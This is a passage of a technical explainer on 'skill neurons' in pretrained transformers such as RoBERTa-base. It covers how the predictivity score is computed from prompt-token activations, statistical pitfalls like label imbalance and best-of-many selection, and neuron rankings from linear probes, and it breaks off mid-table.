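# Skill neurons in pretrained transformers: finding neurons that predict a task's labels and testing whether the model uses them

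## What a skill neuron is and what is claimed for it

A skill neuron is a single unit in a pretrained language model whose activity indicates the answer to a task, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. Wang, Wen and colleagues coined the term in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022). They wanted to know how the skills behind a model's performance are distributed across its parameters, and whether particular neurons encode them. An answer would help people understand these models and might also let them change a model's behaviour or remove parts it does not need.

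Their opening example is one neuron in RoBERTa-base, a language model with 110 million parameters. They ran the model on sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and recorded the neuron's output for each sentence. The output tended to be much higher for positive sentences than for negative ones. RoBERTa-base had learned its weights by filling in missing words in ordinary text, without sentiment labels, and Wang and colleagues did not change them. They trained only a soft prompt, a short run of artificial tokens added to the input, and measured the neuron's output at those tokens.

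To find more such neurons, they scored each one by how often the label could be predicted from whether the neuron's activation was above or below its own average. They called this score predictivity and took the top-ranked neurons as skill neurons, with no fixed cutoff score.

Wang and colleagues conclude that skill neurons not only predict a task's labels but encode the skills the task requires. They also conclude that the model depends on these neurons, that similar tasks share them, and that pretraining, not the later prompt tuning, produced them. They acknowledge that their evidence covers only one model, English text and classification tasks.

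### The feed-forward layer and its neurons

RoBERTa-base is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In RoBERTa-base $d$ is 768 and there are 12 layers. Each layer has two parts. Self-attention lets the vector of one token take in information from the other tokens. The feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately:

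$$FFN(x) = f(xK^\top + b_1)V + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the vector of one token, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of learned weights with $d_m$ rows and $d$ columns each, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants. The function $f$ acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. RoBERTa uses a smoother variant. The width $d_m$ is typically four times $d$ (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025), so RoBERTa-base has 3,072 neurons per layer and 36,864 in the whole model.

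The formula looks like one big operation, but it splits into $d_m$ small ones that run side by side. Write $k_i$ for row $i$ of $K$ and $v_i$ for row $i$ of $V$. Then

$$a_i = f(x \cdot k_i + b_{1,i}), \qquad FFN(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} a_i v_i + b_2$$

A neuron is one term of this sum. Its input weights $k_i$ determine which token vectors activate it, and its activation $a_i$ is the resulting number. The neuron adds its output weight vector $v_i$, scaled by $a_i$, to the layer's output.

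For example, a neuron in a two-dimensional model could have input weights (0.5, 1), constant −1, output weights (2, 0) and ReLU as $f$. For the token vector (1, 2), the sum is 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5, so the activation is 1.5 and the neuron adds (3, 0) to the output. For the token vector (1, 0), the sum is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so the neuron adds nothing.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpreted this structure as a memory. They called the input weights keys, which match patterns in the text, and the output weights values, which the layer retrieves in proportion to the match. The memory reading is an interpretation, but it follows exactly from the layer's algebra that, at a given token, a neuron can affect the rest of the computation only through the vector $a_i v_i$. The transformer adds the layer's output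 to the token's existing vector, and later layers work with the sum.

A neuron's weights stay the same across inputs, but its activation varies across inputs and across the tokens within an input, so any statement about a neuron's "activation" has to specify the token position.

Many newer models use a gated feed-forward layer, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same university group, extends the definition to this design. A neuron is still one hidden unit with one activation per token, but for a token vector $h$ that activation is now the product $(w^{(1)}_i \cdot h)\,\mathrm{SiLU}(w^{(2)}_i \cdot h)$, where $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. The first factor can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

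Some papers use "neuron" differently. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) uses it for each of the 768 dimensions of a word's representation, the vector that a layer outputs. The difference matters most when someone switches a neuron off. Zeroing a feed-forward neuron removes one term from one layer's sum, while zeroing a representation dimension removes everything that attention, the feed-forward neurons and all earlier layers have contributed to that coordinate. A result about representation dimensions may well carry over to feed-forward neurons, but this has to be tested. Below, "neuron" means a feed-forward unit unless otherwise noted.

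### Prompt tuning on a masked language model

RoBERTa-base is a masked language model, pretrained to fill in words hidden by a special mask token. It has no built-in output for "positive review", but a researcher can create one by placing a mask token next to the review and comparing the probabilities the model gives to two chosen words at that position. These are called label words, and Wang and colleagues chose "Positive" and "Negative". The verbalizer is the rule that maps the label words to the task's labels.

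The text around the mask affects how well this works, and people who write it by hand find good wording by trial and error. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed learning a soft prompt instead. Each word in an ordinary prompt has a fixed vector in the model's vocabulary, but the vectors in a soft prompt need not correspond to any word, so training can adjust them freely. They wanted one frozen model to serve many tasks, with only a small prompt stored for each.

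In the experiments of Wang and colleagues the input consists of a mask token, then 127 soft-prompt tokens $p_1, \dots, p_{127}$, then the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ of the review. The soft-prompt vectors start out random. For each training review the procedure computes the probability of the correct label word $y$ at the mask,

$$p(y \mid \text{mask}, p_1, \dots, p_{127}, w_1, \dots, w_n),$$

and nudges the soft-prompt vectors in the direction that raises it. Nothing else moves. With 768 numbers per vector, training adjusts 97,536 numbers, less than a thousandth of the parameter count of the frozen model.

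For finding neurons, the soft prompt doubles as a place to take measurements. Its tokens go through all 12 layers just as words do, and self-attention feeds them information from the review. Each neuron therefore produces an activation at each of the 127 positions, and that activation depends on what the review contains. Reviews vary in length, and a researcher who reads activations at the words has to average them or pick the largest. The soft-prompt positions are the same for every review, and Zhao and colleagues name this as an advantage for features that stretch over many tokens. (They worked with models in which a token can take in information only from earlier tokens, so they put the soft prompt after the text.)

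Prompt tuning leaves $K$ and $V$ exactly as they were after pretraining, so it cannot have built new neurons. It can still have shaped the neurons' activations, because the vector that reaches a neuron at a soft-prompt token depends partly on the trained prompt. The frozen weights therefore don't show that the skill comes entirely from pretraining.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were interpreting single units before transformers became the standard design. In 2015 Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei studied recurrent language models, which read text in order and carry a running state. They described units that tracked the position within a line or whether the text was inside a quotation.

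The best-known case is the sentiment neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a linear classifier to the network's final state to tell positive from negative reviews. The classifier had a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, and OpenAI's plain-language account, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that the team noticed it was using surprisingly few units. One of them tracked sentiment almost by itself. When Radford and colleagues overwrote that unit's value while the network was generating text, the reviews came out positive or negative to match.

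That discovery was made by chance in one model. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues made the search systematic in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). They trained a linear probe, a classifier outside the model, to predict a linguistic property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the model's activations. They then ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. The models were recurrent networks for translation and language modelling. Four of the same researchers applied the approach to pretrained transformers in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). In all this work, a neuron is a dimension of a representation.

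Wang and colleagues studied feed-forward neurons instead of representation dimensions because they were looking for skills in the model's parameters. They also moved from properties of words to whole tasks.

### Three claims about one neuron

Calling the RoBERTa unit a "skill neuron" can mean at least three things:

1. The neuron predicts the label. Someone who sees only its activation can guess, well above chance, whether the review is positive.
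2. The model uses the neuron. If its activation changes, the model's answer changes too.
3. The skill is located there. It resides in this neuron, or in a small group that includes it, and not equally in others.

A skill neuron is defined only by its ability to predict a task's labels. When Wang and colleagues call these neurons crucial for handling tasks, they are also claiming that the model uses them. They started by asking whether specific neurons encode the skills, a question about where in the model the skills are located.

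Prediction is the easiest of these to establish. It requires labelled examples, recorded activations and a count of correct predictions, ideally on examples that weren't used to set the threshold. It doesn't require intervening on the model while it runs.

It is harder to show that the model uses a neuron's information. The literature on probes distinguishes encoded information, which an observer can read off the activations, from used information, which affects the output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the difficulty to the fact that researchers train a probe separately, after the model is finished, without involving the model's own predictions. The predictivity score needs no trained classifier, but it has the same gap because it compares activations with the dataset's labels, not with the model's answers.

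A model could encode something without using it. In the sum above, the neuron adds $a_i v_i$ to a token's vector, but later layers may be insensitive to the direction $v_i$, or other neurons may add something that cancels it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. With soft prompts, a last-layer neuron's activation at a soft-prompt token cannot affect the answer, even if it matches the label perfectly. This is because the model's answer comes from the mask position, and the last layer has no attention step after its feed-forward network to carry information there from other tokens. The same neuron also acts at the mask position, where it may matter a great deal.

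Showing that a model uses a neuron therefore requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the neuron's activation during a run. Researchers can add noise to the activation, set it to zero or fix it at its mean, and then observe the model's behavior. Antverg and Belinkov add that the intervention should change the prediction with respect to the property in question and nothing else. Otherwise the experiment may show only that damaged models perform worse. Repeating the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen neurons partly controls for this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and causal interventions, among other methods, to confirm them.

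A neuron can also be necessary to the model without predicting the label. If its activation were the same for every review, its predictivity would be at chance, but zeroing it might still severely damage the output. This is one reason some researchers select neurons by their estimated effect on the output instead of by their predictivity.

The claim that a skill is located in certain neurons needs the most evidence, because it is also a claim about the other neurons. Even if silencing the top 500 skill neurons ruins the model's performance on film reviews, the skill might depend just as much on thousands of others, and a different 500 might have given equally good results. Evidence for location has to show how well other groups of the same size predict the label, what happens when they are silenced, and whether the model can still do the task without the selected group.

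The sentiment neuron shows how much these claims can differ. A threshold on that one unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier on all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that the unit held almost all the information the network retained about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by removing the unit from the classifier's inputs and retraining the classifier, and accuracy barely changed. They also drew 100 units at random 1,000 times, and most of these draws classified a second set of film reviews more accurately than the sentiment neuron did. Because this compares 100 units with one, it does not show that the neuron is ordinary. The deletion is stronger evidence, because it shows that the other units held enough information to classify sentiment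 without the neuron. Both tests concern a classifier outside the network, so they do not show whether the network uses the neuron, and they do not undermine the finding that overwriting it steers the generated text.

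## Scoring one neuron by how well it predicts the label

Wang and colleagues compute a predictivity score for every neuron from a single run over a set of labelled examples. They record each neuron's activation at every soft-prompt token, then calculate the scores by counting. They considered the more direct method of disturbing each neuron in turn to see how the model's answers change, but rejected it as too much computation, since each of RoBERTa-base's 36,864 neurons would need its own run over the data.

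### From activations to a score

The method starts with a binary task, with labels 0 and 1, and a dataset split into training, validation and test examples. Prompt tuning on the training examples gives a soft prompt $p_1, \dots, p_{127}$. Write $a(N, p_i, x)$ for the activation of neuron $N$ at prompt token $p_i$ when the input is $x$. The baseline activation is its mean over the training set:

$$a_{\text{bsl}}(N, p_i) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{train}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{train}}} a(N, p_i, x)$$

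A neuron has 127 baselines, one for each token, because its typical activation can differ a lot from token to token.

Next come the validation examples. An activation above the baseline counts as a guess of label 1, and anything else as a guess of label 0. The accuracy is the share of guesses that match the label:

$$\text{Acc}(N, p_i) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{val}}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{val}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[a(N, p_i, x) > a_{\text{bsl}}(N, p_i)] = y\,\big]$$

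Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An accuracy of 10% is as useful as one of 90%, because anyone can reverse the guesses. The predictivity at a token therefore takes the better of the two directions:

$$\text{Pred}(N, p_i) = \max\big(\text{Acc}(N, p_i),\; 1 - \text{Acc}(N, p_i)\big)$$

For a whole soft prompt, the neuron gets the score of its best token. Wang and colleagues repeated the tuning five times, with new random starting vectors and a new order of training examples, and averaged the five results:

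$$\text{Pred}(N) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{r=1}^{5} \max_j \text{Pred}\big(N, p_j^{(r)}\big)$$

where $p_j^{(r)}$ is token $j$ of the prompt from run $r$. Sorting all neurons by this number gives the ranking from which they took the skill neurons.

As an invented example, suppose a neuron's baseline at some token is 0.40 and the validation set has ten reviews. Its activations are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 on the five positive reviews, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35 on the five negative ones. Four of the positive reviews are above the baseline and four of the negative ones are below it, so the accuracy is 80%. At another token, the same neuron's accuracy is only 10%. Reversing the guesses there gives 90%, which is higher than 80%, so the neuron's score for this run is 90%. If the five runs give 90, 80, 80, 90 and 80, its predictivity is their average, 84%.

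The order of these steps matters because picking the token with the highest accuracy before reversing guesses would select the 80% token and miss the better one.

The 84% is an average of the best accuracy from each of five runs, not the accuracy of a single classifier. Each run starts from fresh random vectors, so token 12 in one run has no particular relation to token 12 in another, and the best token and direction may differ between runs.

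### Tasks with more than two labels

A threshold can only separate two groups, so Wang and colleagues split tasks with three labels into binary subtasks. In MNLI, for example, each pair of sentences is labeled as entailment (one follows from the other), contradiction, or neutral (neither). They scored neurons once on separating entailment from contradiction, leaving out the neutral pairs, and once on separating neutral pairs from all others. They reused the soft prompts tuned on the full three-label task instead of tuning new ones for each subtask. The final list draws equally from the subtasks, so the top 100 skill neurons for MNLI include 50 from each, with no overlap.

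They treated their tweet task the same way, comparing positive tweets with negative ones and neutral tweets with the rest. The task is the sentiment part of *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that combines seven existing tweet-classification tasks.

To measure accuracy on all three labels, Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the activations of the two subtasks' best neurons, because the neurons' separate predictivities don't give that accuracy. For MNLI, a plot of the two activations against each other shows three distinguishable clusters, one per label.

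AG News has four topics and DBpedia has fourteen, but Wang and colleagues kept only two from each, so neither dataset needed splitting. They used business and sports from AG News, and companies and athletes from DBpedia. They reasoned that recognizing different topics takes different skills, and they wanted a pair of labels that the two datasets roughly share.

### Results on seven tasks

The table gives accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation over the five runs. "Prompt tuning" is the accuracy of the whole model with its trained soft prompt.

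| Task | Decision | Prompt tuning | Top skill neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | film-review sentence positive or negative | 91.8 ± 0.5 | 91.6 ± 0.3 |
| IMDB | film review positive or negative | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 92.0 ± 0.3 |
| Tweet | tweet positive, neutral or negative | 70.0 ± 0.2 | 56.0 ± 3.2 |
| MNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | 76.8 ± 1.8 | 74.7 ± 2.5 |
| QNLI | does the sentence answer the question | 85.7 ± 0.7 | 86.0 ± 0.4 |
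| AG News | business or sports | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 98.9 ± 0.1 |
| DBpedia | company or athlete | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 |

For the five binary tasks, the last column gives the predictivity of one neuron. For Tweet and MNLI, it shows the accuracy of the logistic regression on two neurons, so those two figures also depend on a small trained classifier.

On six of the seven tasks, the neurons come within about two points of the full model. This is striking for SST-2 and QNLI, where one neuron out of 36,864 does about as well as the whole network. Telling companies from athletes is so easy that many neurons could plausibly do it, so the result is less striking there.

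Tweet is the exception, with a gap of 14 points and the largest spread between runs. MNLI went through the same kind of split and lost only two points, so splitting alone may not explain Tweet's gap. It could contribute if a neuron's activation rises steadily from negative through neutral to positive, because a single threshold can't isolate the neutral tweets in the middle.

It is unclear which examples these accuracies come from. Predictivity is defined on the validation set, but a companion table by Wang and colleagues suggests that the Tweet scores come from the test set. The table gives the same kind of score for a randomly initialized model, which gets 48.3% on Tweet, with a deviation of 0.0 over five trials. This matches the share of neutral tweets in the original test set, 5,937 of 12,284 (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2019, *SemEval-2017 Task 4*), whereas the neutral share in the training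 data is about 45%. Most likely, the classifier answered "neutral" every time and Wang and colleagues scored it on the test set, in which case the 56.0% for trained RoBERTa is probably a test figure too.

If so, the Tweet result is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues list 33.3% as the accuracy of random guessing, which is right for picking among three labels at random. But always answering "neutral" gets 48.3%, and the two best neurons beat that by less than eight points.

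The split also affects how to interpret small differences in accuracy. The benchmark that includes SST-2 does not publish its test labels, so Wang and colleagues used the official validation set of 872 sentences as their test set and held back 13,470 training sentences for validation. At an accuracy near 92%, the sampling error is about 0.9 points on 872 sentences and about 0.2 points on 13,470, so a gap of 0.2 points between the neuron and the model is not evidence of a difference on either set.

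Wang and colleagues stopped each tuning run once validation accuracy had failed to rise six times. If the neuron scores also come from the validation examples, then they used the same examples to choose the prompt, to choose the token and the neuron, and to report how well the neuron does.

### Why the best token and not the average

Wang and colleagues tried two alternatives on SST-2: averaging a neuron's score over the prompt tokens instead of taking the maximum, and counting only accuracies above 50%. They report that both "significantly under-estimated" predictivity compared with their own definition. Neither alternative could have scored higher, because an average cannot exceed a maximum, and allowing reversed guesses, as their definition does, never lowers a score. Only the size of the difference is informative, and a higher score is not necessarily a better measure.

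There is still a decent argument for the maximum, because training doesn't push the 127 tokens to play the same role. A neuron might carry the label at a few of them and respond to something else at the others, and averaging would hide such a neuron. But the maximum also gives every neuron 127 chances to match the labels by luck. An average over tokens is harder to inflate, and it favours neurons that carry the label along the whole prompt.

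### Both directions, and the floor at 50%

Earlier studies of feed-forward neurons, including the one by Geva and colleagues, looked only for neurons that become more active when a pattern is present. Wang and colleagues also counted neurons with a negative relationship to the label, comparing them to inhibitory neurons in the brain. A simpler reason to count them is that the numbering of labels is arbitrary. Swapping the codes for positive and negative would turn every accuracy into its complement, and a neuron's score should not change as a result.

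Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, applied the same score to RoBERTa-base and T5. On most datasets, they found some predictive neurons with a positive relationship to the label and others with a negative one. On QNLI, all the relationships were negative, so a search for positive relationships alone would have found no predictive neurons.

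Taking the better direction also means that predictivity can't fall below 50%, so a score of 55% is barely above the minimum, which is chance. Comparing predictivity with ordinary accuracy, which can fall to zero, may therefore mislead. Ackermann and Ohmer also tested their models on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to provoke errors. RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 45.3% on altered SST-2 sentences and to 37.2% on altered pairs of questions from QQP, a dataset about whether two questions mean the same. Almost all neurons had predictivities above the model's accuracy. For RoBERTa this was almost guaranteed, since its accuracy was below 50% on every adversarial set. If the model's answers were also flipped whenever that gave a higher score, its 37.2% would become 62.8%.

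To check for this, Ackermann and Ohmer looked at the neurons' accuracies before any reversal and found that the most predictive neurons still did better than the model. This rules out the reversal as the whole explanation, but the neurons' advantage could still come from picking the best among many.

### Reading activations at the prompt or at the words

Wang and colleagues also tried scoring neurons without the soft prompt, using each neuron's average or maximum activation over the input tokens. On IMDB, they found few highly predictive neurons either way.

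The maximum comes from *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020), which searched transformers for "expert units" that detect a concept. The paper represents each concept with sentences that contain it and sentences that do not. Most of its 1,641 concepts were words in a particular sense, such as "note" meaning a reminder. The maximum suits such concepts well, because a unit that responds strongly to one word will have a high maximum wherever the word occurs. The sentiment of a long review is spread over many words, some of which suggest the opposite verdict ("I expected to love it"), so a single peak may be a poor guide to the verdict. The poor result on IMDB is therefore not evidence against using the maximum to find units that detect word senses.

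The comparison is also not quite even, because the prompt-based score takes the best of 127 positions, while the word-based scores get one number per neuron. With IMDB's 5,000 validation reviews, chance alone would raise the prompt-based score by about two points, which is far too little to explain the gap. But there are also real differences between the positions, and training has fitted the prompt to the labels. Scoring every neuron at one fixed prompt token would show how much the choice among tokens contributes. Wang and colleagues did not explore whether prompt tuning is necessary, and they suspect that there are other ways to find skill neurons.

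Suau and colleagues also used a different measure, average precision, which needs no threshold. It ranks all sentences by a unit's activation and gives the unit a higher score the closer the sentences with the concept are to the top. Only high activation counts as a sign of the concept, so a unit whose activation drops whenever the concept appears gets a low score.

### The mean as a threshold

Using the mean as the threshold requires no fitting and no labels, and the threshold adapts to neurons with large or small activations. If the two labels are equally common and their activations form two compact groups, the mean falls between the groups and so separates the labels.

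The mean activation is a poor threshold when a few activations are extreme. Suppose a neuron gives 0.2 for each of five negative reviews, 0.4 for each of four positive reviews and 4.0 for a fifth positive review. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.4 separates the labels perfectly. But the mean is 0.66, so only the review at 4.0 counts as positive, and the accuracy is 60%. Having more examples of one label than the other causes a milder version of the same problem, because the mean moves towards the more common group and starts to misclassify some of it.

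A fitted threshold would avoid this. Radford and colleagues fitted one to their sentiment neuron, which is reasonable for a single unit. Fitting one for each of 4.7 million neuron-token combinations would make chance matches more likely and require separate examples for fitting and scoring.

The mean used as the baseline also has to come from data similar to the data being scored. Ackermann and Ohmer kept the baselines from the unaltered datasets for their adversarial examples. If the alterations raise a neuron's activations overall, most inputs end up above the baseline, and the neuron's score drops even if its activations for the two labels are as far apart as before.

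Zhao and colleagues dropped the threshold altogether. They computed the Pearson correlation between a neuron's activation $a$ at a prompt token and some number $m$ attached to each example:

$$r = \frac{\sum_n (a_n - \bar a)(m_n - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_n (a_n - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n (m_n - \bar m)^2}}$$

The sums run over the validation examples, and $\bar a$ and $\bar m$ are means. For a binary task $m$ is the label, but it can be any quantity. In one experiment on multiple-choice arithmetic, $m$ was the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The researchers took the neuron whose activation correlated most strongly with the loss and looked at the ten questions on which it was least active. All ten were multiplications in which the last digit was enough to pick out the right option, a property nobody had labelled in the questions.

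Zhao and colleagues' method covers the binary case but may not rank neurons the same way as the 2022 method, although they call it a strict generalization. Accuracy depends only on which side of the baseline an activation falls, whereas correlation depends on how far away it is. In the ten-review example above, the correlation between activation and label is 0.63. If the highest positive activation rises from 0.9 to 9.0 and the baseline stays at 0.40, the accuracy remains 80% but the correlation drops to 0.37.

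Their formula for combining tokens also differs. It takes the largest correlation over the prompt tokens, then the absolute value of that. Read literally, the formula gives 0.1 to a neuron with a correlation of −0.9 at one token and 0.1 at another, so it loses the strong negative relationships that Wang and colleagues deliberately kept. This may just be loose notation.

### Unbalanced labels

Suppose that 90 of 100 validation reviews are positive and that a neuron's activation never changes. The activation never exceeds its own mean, so every guess is "negative" and the accuracy is 10%. Reversing the guesses raises the accuracy to 90%, so the neuron gets a high predictivity even though it carries no information about the label.

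More generally, let $p$ be the share of positive examples and $q$ the share of examples on which a neuron exceeds its baseline. If its activation has nothing to do with the label, its expected accuracy is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Suppose 90% of the reviews are positive ($p = 0.9$). A neuron unrelated to the label scores 50% if it exceeds its baseline on half the inputs. If it does so on only a fifth of them, its accuracy is 26%, so its predictivity is 74%. The rarer the high activations, the closer the score gets to 90%. A good neuron that classifies 80% of both the positive and the negative reviews correctly scores 80%, so it ranks below the constant neuron, which scores 90%.

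This can happen with the tweet data. Rosenthal and colleagues count 19,902 positive and 7,840 negative tweets in the training data, so a constant neuron would score 72% on telling them apart. The majority is reversed in the test data, which has 2,375 positive and 3,972 negative tweets. The same neuron would score 63% there by predicting negative instead of positive.

Sampling equal numbers of each label removes the problem, and the two MNLI subtasks are balanced this way. Accuracy can also be replaced with average recall, which is the share of correct guesses for each label, averaged across the labels. A constant neuron then scores 50% on any binary task, however unbalanced the labels, and the 80% neuron still scores 80%. Rosenthal and colleagues chose average recall as their main measure partly for this reason. Barbieri and colleagues kept it for the sentiment task in their benchmark, but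 Wang and colleagues scored that task by accuracy.

### The best of many neurons

Balancing the labels doesn't rule out luck. In each tuning run the method computes 36,864 × 127 = 4,681,728 accuracies and selects the neurons with the best results. Some accuracies would be high even if no neuron contained any information about the label. Suau and colleagues wrote of their own method that "given the large search space, certain classifiers will perform well".

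The reliability of a neuron's accuracy as a score depends on the number of validation examples. If the labels are balanced, no neuron predicts them better than chance, and the neurons' accuracies are independent, each accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples. The standard deviation is 0.43 percentage points for the 13,470 validation sentences of SST-2 and 5 points for a validation set of 100.

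The best of $M$ such accuracies, counting both directions, lies roughly $z$ standard deviations from 50%, where $z$ solves

$$2M\,(1 - \Phi(z)) = 1$$

and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $M$ = 4,681,728 this gives $z \approx 5.2$.

Averaging over five runs lowers the figure, since a neuron is unlikely to be that lucky in all five. In each run, a useless neuron's best accuracy across the 127 tokens is on average 2.8 standard deviations from 50%. The highest of 36,864 such five-run averages is about 3.7 standard deviations from 50%.

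| Score of neurons with no information | 13,470 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Typical neuron, best of 127 tokens | 51.2% | 64% |
| Best neuron, averaged over five runs | 51.6% | 68% |
| Best neuron in a single run | 52.2% | 76% |

These are estimates, and the independence assumption is wrong in two ways that have opposite effects. Tokens of the same prompt probably give similar activations, which means fewer independent chances of a high score and therefore lower scores. But the five runs share one model and one set of validation examples, so a neuron that happens to fit those examples in one run may well fit them in the next, and averaging lowers the scores less than it would if the runs were independent. If the runs were identical, the single-run figures would apply.

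On SST-2, a score of 91.6% is nearly 40 points above anything luck could produce with 13,470 examples, and luck doesn't explain the scores on the other large datasets either. Neurons in an untrained model also score higher than luck allows on several tasks, so a score above this floor does not yet indicate a skill learned in pretraining. With only 100 examples, as in a small hand-labelled set, a predictivity of 70% would be barely distinguishable from noise.

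Even when the dataset is large, luck affects which neuron ranks first. When many neurons and tokens predict the label about equally well, the highest score partly reflects chance. On IMDB the best neuron scored 92.0% and the full model 91.6%. With 5,000 validation reviews, the sampling error at that accuracy is about 0.4 points, so we would expect a lead of this size from picking the highest of many scores. It gives no reason to think that the neuron predicts the label better than the model does.

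To correct for both effects, researchers can choose the neuron, token and direction on one part of the labelled examples and measure accuracy on another. They can also find the chance floor for a particular dataset by shuffling the validation labels, repeating the count and recording the best score, which takes little compute because the activations are already saved. Shuffling preserves the label proportions and the similarities between neurons, so it accounts for both without assuming that the neurons are independent.

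## Ranking neurons with linear probes

A linear probe predicts the label from many neurons at once by multiplying each neuron's activation by a learned weight and adding the results. Researchers can then rank the neurons by their weights or by how much each one improves the prediction. Unlike predictivity, which scores each neuron separately, these rankings depend on which other neurons the probe includes.

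Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1, equally often, and a disturbance $n$ is −2, 0 or 2, equally often and unrelated to the label. Neuron A's activation is $y + n$ and neuron B's is $n$. With the mean as the threshold, A predicts the label correctly two thirds of the time and B half the time, so B has the lowest possible predictivity. But A minus B is $y$, so a probe with weights 1 and −1 is always right, and it gives A and B weights of equal size. B carries no information about the label on its own, but the probe uses it to subtract the disturbance from A.

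Reading neurons jointly also makes the search much larger. The neurons of RoBERTa-base form about 680 million pairs, and no known method finds the best group of $k$ neurons efficiently in general. The methods below all simplify the search, and each tends to select certain kinds of neuron. Except in the work on k-sparse probes, the studies use "neuron" to mean a dimension of a representation.

### Ranking by the weights of the probe

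Dalvi and colleagues rank neurons with logistic regression. With two labels and activations $a_1, \dots, a_d$, the probe's probability for the positive label is

$$p(+ \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j a_j)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ to minimize

$$-\sum_n \log p(y_n \mid a^{(n)}) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$$

The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probability. The other two, the L1 and L2 penalties, penalize large weights, and the researcher sets their strengths $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The ranking orders neurons by $|w_j|$, from largest to smallest.

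With more than two labels, each neuron has one weight per label. For each label, Dalvi and colleagues list the neurons that together make up a small percentage of the total absolute weight, then raise the percentage step by step and add the new neurons. Antverg and Belinkov noticed that this gives every label an equal share of the list. If ten neurons matter for one label and two for another, the top ten contain five for each, including three that don't matter. They instead ranked neurons by their average absolute weight across labels.

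Dalvi and colleagues tested their ranking by keeping only the top or bottom 10% of neurons. The table shows the results for one task, predicting the part of speech of English words from a translation model's activations.

| Neurons available | Others set to zero, same probe | Probe retrained |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

Retraining shows that the bottom neurons hold a lot of information. Zeroing makes them look almost useless because the original probe learned its weights with all neurons present and gave the bottom ones almost no weight. A low rank therefore means only that this probe could do without the neuron, which may still be informative. The baseline for comparison is 91.6%, the accuracy from giving every word its most frequent tag without using any neurons.

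The size of a weight also depends on the scale of the activation. If a neuron's activations were ten times larger, a weight one tenth the size would have the same effect on the prediction, and the neuron would fall in the ranking even though it carried the same information. Rescaling all neurons' activations to the same variance before training the probe removes this problem. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) suspected that weight rankings are sensitive to variance, to correlations between neurons and to the regularization penalty.

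Dalvi and colleagues set the penalty strengths by hand. The follow-up on transformers, *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, automates the choice by maximizing

$$S = 0.5\,(A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{bottom}}) - 0.5\,(A_{\text{no penalty}} - A_{\text{penalty}})$$

The first bracket is the accuracy gap between keeping the top 20% of neurons and keeping the bottom 20%, and the second is the accuracy lost to the penalty. The paper then presents the same gap on test data as evidence that the ranking works. The gap is real, but the penalties were chosen partly to widen it.

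### Two nearly identical neurons under L1 and L2

Suppose neurons A and B have the same activation $a$ on every input. The probe adds up $w_A a + w_B a = (w_A + w_B)\,a$, so its predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights. If the best sum is 2, the penalties for three ways of splitting it are:

| $w_A$ | $w_B$ | L1: $\lvert w_A\rvert + \lvert w_B\rvert$ | L2: $w_A^2 + w_B^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
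| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

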